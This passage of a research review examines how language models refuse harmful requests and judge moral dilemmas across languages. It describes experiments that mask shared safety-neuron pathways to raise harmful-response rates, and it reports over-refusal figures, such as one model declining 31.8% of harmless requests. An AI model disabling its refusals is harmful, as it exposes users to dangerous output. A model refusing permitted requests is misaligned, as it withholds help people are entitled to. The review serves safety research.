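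In the other method, Miao and colleagues tested for influence by replacing a safety neuron's activity on harmful requests with its average on ordinary ones and measuring how much the safety neurons in the next layer changed. They kept a connection if this effect was much larger than that of random neurons. The connections found by either method form the language's safety pathway, and the part that also appears in English is the shared pathway.

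They then masked the shared pathways, setting the neurons to their average activity on ordinary requests. These are the harmful-response rates, averaged over the languages other than English:

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Random pathways masked | Shared pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
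| Qwen3 8B | AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Random neurons are a weak comparison because most neurons have nothing to do with refusal. A better comparison is with safety neurons that were about as important individually but belonged to no pathway. In Qwen3, masking those neurons raised the rate on AdvBench-x by 9.3 points, while masking the pathway neurons raised it by 61.1. The connections between layers therefore seem to matter, as well as the importance of individual neurons.

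Oddly, masking only the shared pathways did more damage to Qwen3 on AdvBench-x than masking the full pathways that contain them (91.7% against 82.7%). Some of the unshared neurons may work against refusal, or the measurements may be noisy.

Miao and colleagues interpret their findings as action failure. A model can answer a general-knowledge question in a language and still comply with a harmful request in it, so they reason that the model understands the language but the request doesn't activate the pathway to refusal. This is a fair argument against comprehension failure, at least when the harmful answers make sense. But the request could equally fail to activate the pathway because the model didn't recognise the harm. The masking experiments show that models use the same neurons to refuse in many languages, but this is little evidence about the cases where they don't refuse.

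### Training under 1% of the weights

Miao and colleagues then trained only the neurons in the English safety pathway, on the harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. These are the harmful-response rates on MultiJail, averaged over twelve languages:

| Model | Weights trained | Before | Random pathways trained | English pathway trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
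| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59% | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

In Gemma and Qwen, the choice of neurons accounted for most of the reduction. In Llama, training random pathways achieved most of it, so the translated examples must have been the main cause. Miao and colleagues also ran the full training for more rounds and at a higher learning rate, which makes that comparison less clean. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, matched their result in Gemma and came close in Llama (5.9%), but not in Qwen (24.9%).

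The largest improvements were in languages that started with high rates. On AdvBench-x, Llama's rate fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. Scores on multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most 1.2 points in Llama and Qwen. Qwen's rate of refusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while the rate fell in the other two models. The researchers do not break down these refusals by language.

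Zhang and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results by training 0.51% to 0.57% of the weights. Average MultiJail rates across seven languages fell from 10.9% to 1.6% in Gemma, from 19.9% to 8.8% in Qwen and from 31.5% to 2.2% in Llama. They describe the gains from training random neurons as marginal, although doing so cut Llama's rate to 13.1%.

The exact rates are uncertain. Both studies used GPT-4o as the judge. When Miao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, the two agreed on 97% of answers in English but only 65% in Swahili, 66% in Nepali and 67% in Bengali. The trained models still did better than the originals with either judge. The studies also report different rates before any training, such as 72.9% and 40.1% for Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali on AdvBench-x.

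### When English examples are enough

Miao and colleagues use a short calculation to explain when training on English refusals should help another language. Let g_E be the gradient of the loss in English, a list of how much the loss would change with each weight, and g_L the gradient in the other language, both restricted to the shared pathway. One small training step of size η changes the other language's loss by about

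−η ( g_L · g_E + α |g_L|² )

where α is the weight on training examples in that language. With English examples alone, α is 0, and the loss falls only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. As an invented example with two weights, let g_E be (2, 1) and g_L be (1, −3). Their product is −1, so English training makes refusals in the other language slightly worse. Setting α to 1 adds 10, and the loss falls.

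On this account, safety training in English carries over to another language only if the two languages share neurons and need similar changes to them. As a rough check, the researchers compared how strongly each shared neuron distinguishes harmful from ordinary requests in English and in the other languages. The patterns in every other language resembled the English one, generally more closely in languages with more pretraining text. This fits Shen and colleagues' view that pretraining limits how far refusals spread.

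Training on English examples alone gave inconsistent results. In Gemma, it cut the average rate of harmful responses on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9% in Miao and colleagues' study, but raised it from 10.9% to 23.5% in Zhang and colleagues' study. In Qwen, both studies found MultiJail rates of 22% to 23% after English-only training, compared with 8% to 9% after multilingual training.

Safety training in several languages transferred more reliably to a language left out of the data. When Miao and colleagues left out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali in turn, Gemma's average MultiJail rate in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate remained highest in Bengali, where it fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, even though the training data still included Nepali, a related language. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's rate in Bengali fell by about four-fifths even though they left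 Bengali out of training.

Since this training contained no Bengali, Gemma and Llama must already have understood many Bengali requests well enough to refuse them. Failure to understand the requests is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in Bengali. It is unclear whether the training made the models better at recognising harmful requests or at acting on that recognition. Testing whether a harm probe separates harmful Bengali requests from harmless lookalikes better after training could help settle this, but neither study did so. Neither study included Twi, Hausa or Amharic, the languages in which Oppong and colleagues found the least of the English signal.

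## Do a model's moral judgements change with the language of the question?

Refusal experiments mostly use requests that almost anyone would call harmful, so they reveal little about a model's judgement where people disagree. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models gave conflicting verdicts on about a fifth of everyday moral dilemmas when the same text appeared in English and in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. Random inconsistency could explain much of that, but it can't easily explain why most models judge people more leniently when they reason in Chinese than in English.

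### Seven value concepts in 16 languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for moral concepts in hidden states before anyone had compared many verdicts across languages. They studied commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism (the ethics of maximising well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. For each concept, they took pairs of English texts that differ on it, such as a harmless and a harmful instruction, and translated them into 15 other languages with Google Translate. They calculated a vector v for each concept in each language the way Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction, but with the positive and negative texts in place of harmful and harmless requests.

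To check that v captured the concept, they counted how often v · h, where h is a text's hidden state, was higher for the positive text in new pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

The tests covered three families of models, Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ, the last of which is an open family with a more even mix of languages. Averaged over the seven concepts, accuracy was at least 65% in every language known to be in a model's pretraining data. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest accuracy, in Chichewa, and the largest passed 81% in 10 of its 12 languages.

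The vectors for a concept were more similar between some languages than others. In the smallest Llama 2, the English vectors were unlike the others, which resembled one another more. That is odd if the shared space lies closest to English, though the model may draw finer distinctions in English, which makes up nine-tenths of its training text. In BLOOMZ, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each with 0.5% or less of the pretraining data. Tamil and Telugu, which are related, still had vectors very similar to each other.

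Xu and colleagues also tested whether one language's vector works in another. They counted transfer from language A to language B as successful if A's vector sorted B's texts at least as accurately as B's own vector did. In Llama 2 and Qwen, transfer succeeded mostly from languages with more training text to languages with less. In BLOOMZ it succeeded in both directions, except for the languages with the least text. A vector from a language with little training text is probably a noisy average, so another language's vector can easily be more accurate. However, Xu and colleagues report that differences in accuracy don't fully explain the pattern.

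These results support the concept test for a value core. They are less relevant to the evaluation test, because the labels came from English datasets and the researchers translated them along with the texts. A model can separate acts that English-speaking annotators called wrong from those they called fine, yet give different verdicts when asked. Some pairs were also easy to tell apart by topic, a weakness that later work on harmless lookalikes found in probes for harm.

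### Verdicts compared with human judgements

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), the study with the widest coverage of languages, tested 19 models in over 100 languages on trolley problems, dilemmas about who lives and who dies in an accident. It compared the models' choices with 40 million human responses from more than 200 countries. Most models did not match human preferences well, but they matched them about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

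A model can match human judgements equally well in two languages and still judge differently in each. Suppose 70% of people would save the larger group. A model that saves it 50% of the time in one language and 90% in another is 20 points from the human figure in both. If models match people poorly in every language, there is also little room for a gap in alignment between languages to appear.

Farid and colleagues did find a gap. In the latest version of their paper, they tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. They used four datasets:

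- MoralExceptQA has 148 English scenarios about breaking a rule, and ETHICS has over 130,000 English items on five aspects of morality. Farid and colleagues translated both.
- CMoralEval is a Chinese test written and labelled by Chinese annotators. They translated a sample of 6,072 items.
- UniMoral has dilemmas and judgements collected separately from speakers of each language. They used 194 items per language.

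The models reasoned step by step in the language of the question and then gave a verdict. Farid and colleagues scored the verdicts with weighted F1, a measure of agreement with the human labels on which 1 is perfect. English naturally did best on the English datasets. It also did best on UniMoral, where each language has its own human judgements:

| Language | Score on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
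| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

On the Chinese dataset, Russian scored highest at 0.51, closely followed by English, Chinese and Spanish. The claim in the paper's introduction that English leads regardless of where the labels come from is therefore too strong. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would score about 0.5, so the models did little better than chance on this dataset in any language, and the order of the languages means little.

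The same arithmetic casts doubt on the Hindi score of 0.32. If the correct answers are evenly split, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, so the Hindi result may reflect a tendency to choose one option, or answers in the wrong format, more than unusual values. It is also unclear whether the UniMoral items are comparable across languages. Farid and colleagues describe the scenarios as native to each language community, in which case the English dilemmas may be easier. But they also report how often verdicts differ between languages on this dataset, and that measure requires the same scenarios in each language.

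Farid and colleagues then had a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate which ethical theories appeared in Qwen3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was most common in five languages, and deontological reasoning was most common in Hindi. They conclude that verdicts differ between languages although the reasoning is largely shared. Part of that agreement comes from the prompts, which were the same in every language and many of which told the model which ethical theory to apply.

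Local human values did not explain the models' choices well either. UniMoral records its annotators' moral values, and Farid and colleagues tested whether these predicted what the models chose. Concern for others' suffering did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and no value did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 items per language, the test could detect only fairly strong links, but it found no evidence that a model adopts Hindi speakers' values when it answers in Hindi.

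### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

In most tests, the question and the model's reasoning are in the same language, so a difference in moral judgements could come from either. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by also testing mismatched pairs, such as an English dilemma with reasoning in Chinese.

One study used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval into the same form. In one Reddit story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model's verdict was against the parents when the story was in English and in their favour when it was translated into Chinese.

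Let Y(s, t) be the percentage of dilemmas in which the model blames the narrator when the dilemma is in language s and the reasoning is in language t. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are

reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

dilemma effect = ½ ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

Here is an invented example:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
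|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 45% | 37% |
| Chinese dilemma | 43% | 34% |

Changing the language of the reasoning moves the figure by 8 points in the first row and 9 in the second, so the reasoning effect averages 8.5 points. Changing the language of the dilemma moves it by 2 and 3 points, so the dilemma effect averages 2.5. An ordinary test would compare only 45% with 34% and could not show how much of the 11-point difference comes from each cause.

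Li and colleagues ran 13 models, but only nine completed all four conditions. Two of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, would not reason in Chinese when told to. Averaged over the nine models, the effects were:

| Dilemmas | Dilemma effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
| Chinese | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |

Li and colleagues describe this as roughly twice the variance, but the doubled quantity is the average size of the shift. The shift also varied widely between models. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, shifted by more than 20 points with the language of its reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 shifted by less than 3 points with the language of either the question or its reasoning.

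Changing the language of the reasoning did not flip many more individual verdicts than changing the language of the dilemma in any of the nine models, and on the Chinese dilemmas it flipped fewer in seven of them. It can still shift the overall rate of blame more if its flips go more consistently in one direction. Suppose each change flips 15 verdicts in 100. If the language of the reasoning turns 11 of them lenient and 4 harsh, the rate of blame falls by 7 points. If the language of the dilemma turns 9 lenient and 6 harsh, it falls by only 3. The first looks like a systematic effect and the second more like noise.

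Nearly all the models already blamed the narrator less often than people did, and most became even more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese.

The cause of the reasoning effect is harder to identify. The researchers told the model to be a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so it may have adopted a character as well as a language. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning was associated with lenient verdicts. When the researchers asked for Chinese answers that apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English about Chinese dilemmas. Among the models that mostly followed it, the reasoning effect on the Chinese dilemmas was 1.6 times the dilemma effect, rather than twice.

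### Harsher verdicts or different priorities?

A model that is more lenient in Chinese could be weighing different things, or it could be weighing the same things and setting a higher bar for blame. To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five language models rate each dilemma on dimensions from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people's moral judgements respond to. These were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, purity and authority, with authority split into family and society. They then fitted an equation for each model in each condition:

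log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₇m₇

where P is the probability that the model blames the narrator, each m is a rating, and each β measures how much that rating sways the verdict. The first term, β₀, is the model's general severity. If only β₀ changes with the language, the model keeps its priorities and becomes stricter or more lenient.

The order of the seven weights stayed similar across conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues call this calibration drift without value drift. With seven items, however, swapping three neighbouring pairs still gives a correlation of about 0.89, so priorities may have changed somewhat. Li and colleagues also argue in their conclusion that reasoning in another language can activate genuinely different moral frameworks, which fits poorly with calibration drift alone. The ratings also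 describe only broad themes, so two models could give loyalty the same weight and still disagree about what it requires.

A model whose judgements change in severity with the language falls between having a value core and lacking one. The same considerations would be available to it in every language, but it would fail the evaluation test, which requires it to judge the same act equally wrong in each.

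### Answers that should depend on the language

Some differences between languages are sensible. Someone who asks in Hindi how much money to give at a wedding probably lives in India, so American customs would be a poor basis for the answer.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested how far models make such assumptions. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural details, and translated them from English into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five open models answered each question ten times in each language. They then translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It usually chose the culture associated with the language the answer was first written in. The answers therefore contained cues to that language, though some may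 have been awkward phrases left by the translation.

The quality of the advice varied too. A model acting as judge consistently gave lower scores to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to answers in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check the judge for bias, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. A Swahili speaker can therefore get appropriate local examples along with worse advice that the examples do not make up for.

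A moral verdict can reasonably vary with context. Whether someone did wrong by not supporting an elderly parent may depend on local law and on what the family expected. But the language of a question doesn't reliably indicate where it is set, since Spanish speakers, for example, live under many different laws and customs. If a question names the country and describes the relevant customs, this reason for varying the verdict no longer applies, and a model with a value core should give the same answer in every language.

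### How much disagreement does noise produce?

A model's verdict also changes when someone rewords a question in the same language, so some disagreement between languages proves nothing about values. Suppose a model has a single underlying verdict on each yes-or-no scenario and departs from it at random with probability e in each language. The two answers then differ when exactly one of them departs:

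P(disagree) = 2e(1 − e)

If a model's English and Spanish verdicts are each wrong on 10% of scenarios, and the errors are independent, the verdicts disagree on 18% of scenarios. Farid and colleagues found the same rate of disagreement between English and Spanish verdicts on the English datasets, so a model with a perfect value core and a modest error rate could produce their figure. Real errors tend to fall on the same difficult scenarios, which would lower the disagreement for a given error rate.

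The direct test is to measure both kinds of disagreement on the same items:

language effect = disagreement between languages − disagreement between paraphrases in one language

If English paraphrases changed the verdict on 12% of scenarios, only 6 of the 18 points would be due to the change of language. No study seems to have made this comparison for moral judgements. Jain and Chopra came closest, testing Qwen3 14B on cultural knowledge. Its accuracy varied across six languages more than chance would explain (Kruskal–Wallis statistic 45.5), but adding various random strings to the questions instead produced no more variation than chance would (1.0). But unlike paraphrases, random strings leave the wording intact, and the test covers facts about countries, not moral verdicts.

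Each source of disagreement calls for its own check:

| Source of disagreement | Check | Result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | reword the question in one language | verdicts change about as often as between languages |
| Translation | use another translator or native speakers | the difference between languages changes or disappears |
| Reasonable sensitivity to context | state the country and its customs | the difference disappears |
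| Different evaluations | make all three checks | the difference remains |

To check the role of translation, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google Translate instead of language models, and the reasoning effect was still about twice the dilemma effect. Noise is also unlikely to explain the shift towards leniency, because random errors should not all change judgements in the same direction. Nobody has tested whether that shift remains when the story clearly states where the people in it live.

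If models understood a scenario equally well in two languages and still reached opposite verdicts after all of these checks, that would be evidence against a value core. It would be stronger evidence if researchers could change a model's view of an act in English without affecting its verdict in Hindi. Ordinary inconsistency is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues note that bilingual people also judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often more leniently, and few would conclude that these people have two sets of values.

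### Do languages share the neurons behind stereotypes?

Researchers can use stereotypes to look for shared evaluations inside a model, because tests of social bias exist in several languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied small Llama, Gemma and Olmo models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They gave the models sentences with a blank that either a stereotyped or a less stereotyped word could fill. For each neuron, they raised its activity in steps from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the gap between the two words' probabilities. They took the 500 neurons with the largest effect as that language's bias neurons.

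Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons. The highest overlap was between English and Chinese in Llama, where Chinese and Filipino shared only 12%. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the neurons are largely distinct and that languages with plenty of training text share more of them. But each model has over 300,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would share less than one on average, far below even the lowest overlap of 33. The overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap within one language, since two different sets of English sentences might pick out rather different neurons too.

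Another possible cause of the low figure for Filipino is that the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while those in the other languages covered up to seven kinds of bias. The neurons also affect more than bias. Switching them off cut Llama's bias score by 85%, but lowered its accuracy on general knowledge tests from 53.5% to 43.2%.

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, asked whether parts of a model have the same effect in each language, which is closer to what a value core requires. In one of their examples, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, though the text does not give enough information to tell. Llama 3.1 8B chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch. Turkish was the only language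 in which it answered that it could not tell.

They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond more to the stereotyped answer than to the alternative, switched off one feature at a time, and measured how bias changed in English, Spanish and Dutch. A feature counted as shared if its effect was stable across the three, meaning that

(standard deviation of the effects) / (average size of the effects) < 0.5

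If removing a feature changes the bias score by −0.10, −0.08 and −0.12, the ratio is about 0.2 and the feature counts as shared. If the changes are −0.10, +0.02 and −0.05, the ratio is about 0.9 and the feature does not count as shared. Only 6% to 18% of the features counted as shared, depending on the set of autoencoders, and none had a stable effect across social categories such as age and disability.

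This is the clearest evidence that most of what drives stereotyped answers differs between languages, but noise could inflate the difference here too. In two of the four sets of autoencoders, removing a feature had almost no effect on average. When effects are that small, measurement error dominates the ratio, and a feature that has the same effect in every language would still fail the test. Consistent with this, the set with the largest effects had the highest share of stable features, 18%, but the set with the next largest effects had only 6%.

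Tumurchuluun and colleagues also found that a probe could read stereotype-related information best in the middle layers, while the hidden states influenced the answer most in the last layer. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. The late peak is partly expected, because the last hidden state directly determines the answer. The early peak shows that a model can encode a stereotype well before it produces an answer, which leaves many layers in which the language of the question could change the result.

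## Can refusals be extended to every language, and what is lost?

Developers can make a model refuse more reliably in many languages with very little data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, translated 100 harmful requests into six languages and used them to cut Llama 3.1 8B's average compliance rate from 32% to 6%. Such methods do far less for languages that a model handles very poorly. Some of these methods also make models refuse harmless requests or do worse at maths. Methods that pull other languages towards English can also make a model worse at answering questions about the places where people speak those languages.

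### Copying the English preference for safe answers

Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) relies on a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to a harmful one. For a request with a safe answer y₁ and a harmful answer y₂, the reward gap is

gap = log p(y₁) / n₁ − log p(y₂) / n₂

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer and n is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length is necessary because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and longer texts are less probable. Over 100 requests, Llama's average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token of the safe answer was therefore almost five times as probable as one of the harmful answer, while in Swahili it was only 5% more probable. Llama failed to refuse 9% of these requests in English and 57% in Swahili.

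MPO trains the model to have the English gap in the other languages too, by minimising

loss = (β · gap in the other language − gap in English)² + |h − h₀|²

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues set the constant β to 1 for Llama. With Llama's average gaps, the first term is (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.3, and it reaches zero when the Swahili gap is 1.58. The second term keeps the hidden state h for the English request close to its original value h₀. Removing this term slightly lowered the model's compliance rate, but it also reduced the quality of its answers to ordinary instructions from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

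These are compliance rates on MultiJail. The average also includes Chinese and Arabic.

| Model | Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 14.6% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 6.4% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MPO | 2.2% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 2.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% | 11.0% |
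| Gemma 2 9B | MPO | 0.6% | 7.0% | 16.5% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 12.7% | 15.9% | 73.0% | 98.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MPO | 7.3% | 8.9% | 53.7% | 92.4% | 30.3% |

DPO used the same translated examples, so Llama's further improvement with MPO comes from the English gap. Qwen improved little in Swahili, and MPO can't teach a model a language it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as failures to refuse and note that Qwen often gave them in Bengali and Swahili, so much of its 98% failure rate probably comes from irrelevant answers.

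MPO's results depend heavily on which language's gap it copies. Copying Arabic instead of English lowered Llama's average rate only to 17.0%. Copying Swahili raised it to 44.5% and Bengali to 58.2%, so both made the model less safe than no training at all. For Qwen, which was trained heavily on Chinese, copying the Chinese gap worked better than copying the English one. Giving every request the same target of 1.58 brought only limited gains. MPO therefore copies how strongly the model objects to each particular request in English, not just a general level of strictness.

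### Aligning hidden states and editing weights

In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a consistency loss by Bu and colleagues (2026), an extra training term that makes the model's hidden states in different languages point in the same direction. It needs no answers in the target languages, which saves the cost of producing them, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that it improves generalisation across languages. However, Wang and colleagues found that in other languages, harmful requests can differ from harmless ones in the same direction as in English but by too little to trigger a refusal. If the loss compares only directions, it might not correct this.

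Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, changed the weights with a single calculation instead of training. They first looked for safety neurons, which respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. Turning up the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but unevenly, and low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English. They then calculated the change Δ to the neurons' input weights that minimises

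|XΔ − D|² + γ|ZΔ|² + λ|Δ|²

X is the input that the neurons receive from harmful requests in the other languages, and D is how far the neurons' activity falls short of its level in English. Z is the input from harmless requests. The first term closes the gap with English, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. The constants γ and λ set the balance between the three terms.

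Suppose, as an invented example with one weight, that a harmful Bengali request gives an input of 2 and the neuron falls short by 3, while a harmless request gives an input of 1. Without the last two terms, the best change to the weight is 1.5, which closes the gap but also raises the neuron's activity on the harmless request by 1.5. If γ is 4 and λ is 0, the best change is 0.75, which closes half the gap and halves the side effect. A real neuron has thousands of input weights, so the calculation can find a change that affects only harmful requests, but only if the model represents the two kinds of request differently in that language. The probes for harm suggest that this difference is very small in Amharic.

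Liang and colleagues tested small models on 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. These are the numbers of unsafe answers in two of the languages, with MPO for comparison:

| Model | Language | Original | Edited | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
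| Qwen2.5 7B | Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

Editing made Hebrew slightly worse in both Llama models tested. In every model, accuracy on multilingual maths and general knowledge fell by at most 2.5 points. But the calculation is sensitive to its examples. Without one of its two sets of anchor examples, the smallest Llama lost almost all its ability at maths and gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, compared with 28% before any editing.

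Soteria, which Banerjee and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention part. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, it traces harmful answers in each language to particular heads and steers only those, changing a small fraction of the model's parameters. They report that policy violations fell drastically with no loss of language quality, even in low-resource languages. Like the pathway training of Miao and colleagues, Soteria relies on a small part of the model having a large effect on refusals.

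### Guard models or translation into English

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful text. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several that use local data. For CultureGuard, researchers had language models write examples reflecting local cultures in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, then filtered them and had native speakers check them. A guard model trained on 386,000 of these examples did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore, covers harms specific to the country and text that mixes Singlish with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Its developers found that adding plain translations to its training data made it worse.

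It is cheaper to translate the text into English and use an English classifier. Bell and colleagues (2025), as described in the review, found that this beat multilingual toxicity classifiers in most low-resource languages. This is compatible with the LionGuard finding, because LionGuard's developers translated the training data, while Bell and colleagues translated the text to be checked. English classifiers have far more training examples, which can outweigh a mediocre translation when the alternative is a classifier that has seen almost no text in the language. But translation can lose the harmful meaning, as Liang and colleagues point out, and it adds a step to every conversation. Even if the translation is perfect, an English classifier may not recognise a Singaporean slur.

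### Languages missing from the training data

Few of the 2,191 languages in class 0 are likely to have their own safety data soon, so it matters whether these remedies work in languages they were not built on. The evidence is uneven. Zhao and colleagues tested MPO on the languages they trained on, and also on requests that combine up to ten languages, where Llama's compliance rate fell from 18.1% to 1.6%. Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot" because the requests were new, but they had translated the examples for their calculation into the target languages.

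Some newer studies left languages out of training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a method in which the model acts as its own teacher, so training needs no answers in the target languages. Its training data included only four of the ten test languages, and it reports that safety also improved in the other six. Lemofouet and colleagues report that CultureGuard transferred to new languages too.

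Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran the largest test, in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They turned harmful English requests into templates, translated them, and filled in the details separately for each language. Some details were generic and some were local, such as a real organisation or event. Others were harmless, which turned the request into an ordinary question with nearly the same wording. The training data covers 44 languages and the main test covers 60. Training reduced harmful answers almost as much in the languages missing from the training data as in those it included.

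Their results also show that the gap between languages persists in some recent open models. In the main test, Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests and to 13.7% of the translated ones. But Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English, with 13.0% compared with 5.3% for the translations. Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both.

### Harmless requests, maths and confusing teachers

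In the main 60-language test, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated requests, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5 27B matched its safety and refused 3.5% of the harmless requests, so the trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals is not inevitable. But on a second set of requests, Qwen3.5 refused 17.0% of the harmless ones.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured what their own training cost. They fine-tuned models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless requests and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own answers. The maths score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems:

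| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| | fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | fine-tuning and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | fine-tuning and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Apertus 8B | original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
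| | fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | fine-tuning and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning made all three models refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed most of this increase in Llama and all of it in Apertus, but Olmo still refused seven times as many as before fine-tuning. No model recovered its maths score. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data and the aggressive fine-tuning caused the loss, in which case better data might avoid much of it.

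The refusal rates may overstate wrongful refusals, because some of the requests labelled harmless are debatable. Native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often felt that a softened request could still be harmful in some situations. Only one or two people checked the labels in each language.

MPO and weight editing may also make models refuse harmless questions, but the main tests in the studies did not measure this. Those tests covered general knowledge, maths and, for MPO, conversation, and a model that refuses harmless questions in Bengali could still do well on all of them.

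Learning refusals from another model can even make a model less safe. Distillation trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 study that used distillation to teach open multilingual models the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Resistance to jailbreaks improved in both high- and low-resource languages, but when the researchers kept all of the teacher's answers, harmful-response rates rose by up to 16.6 points. They attribute the rise to ambiguous refusals, which make it harder for the student model to learn what to refuse. Filtering these out made the increase smaller.

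### What aligning languages does to local knowledge

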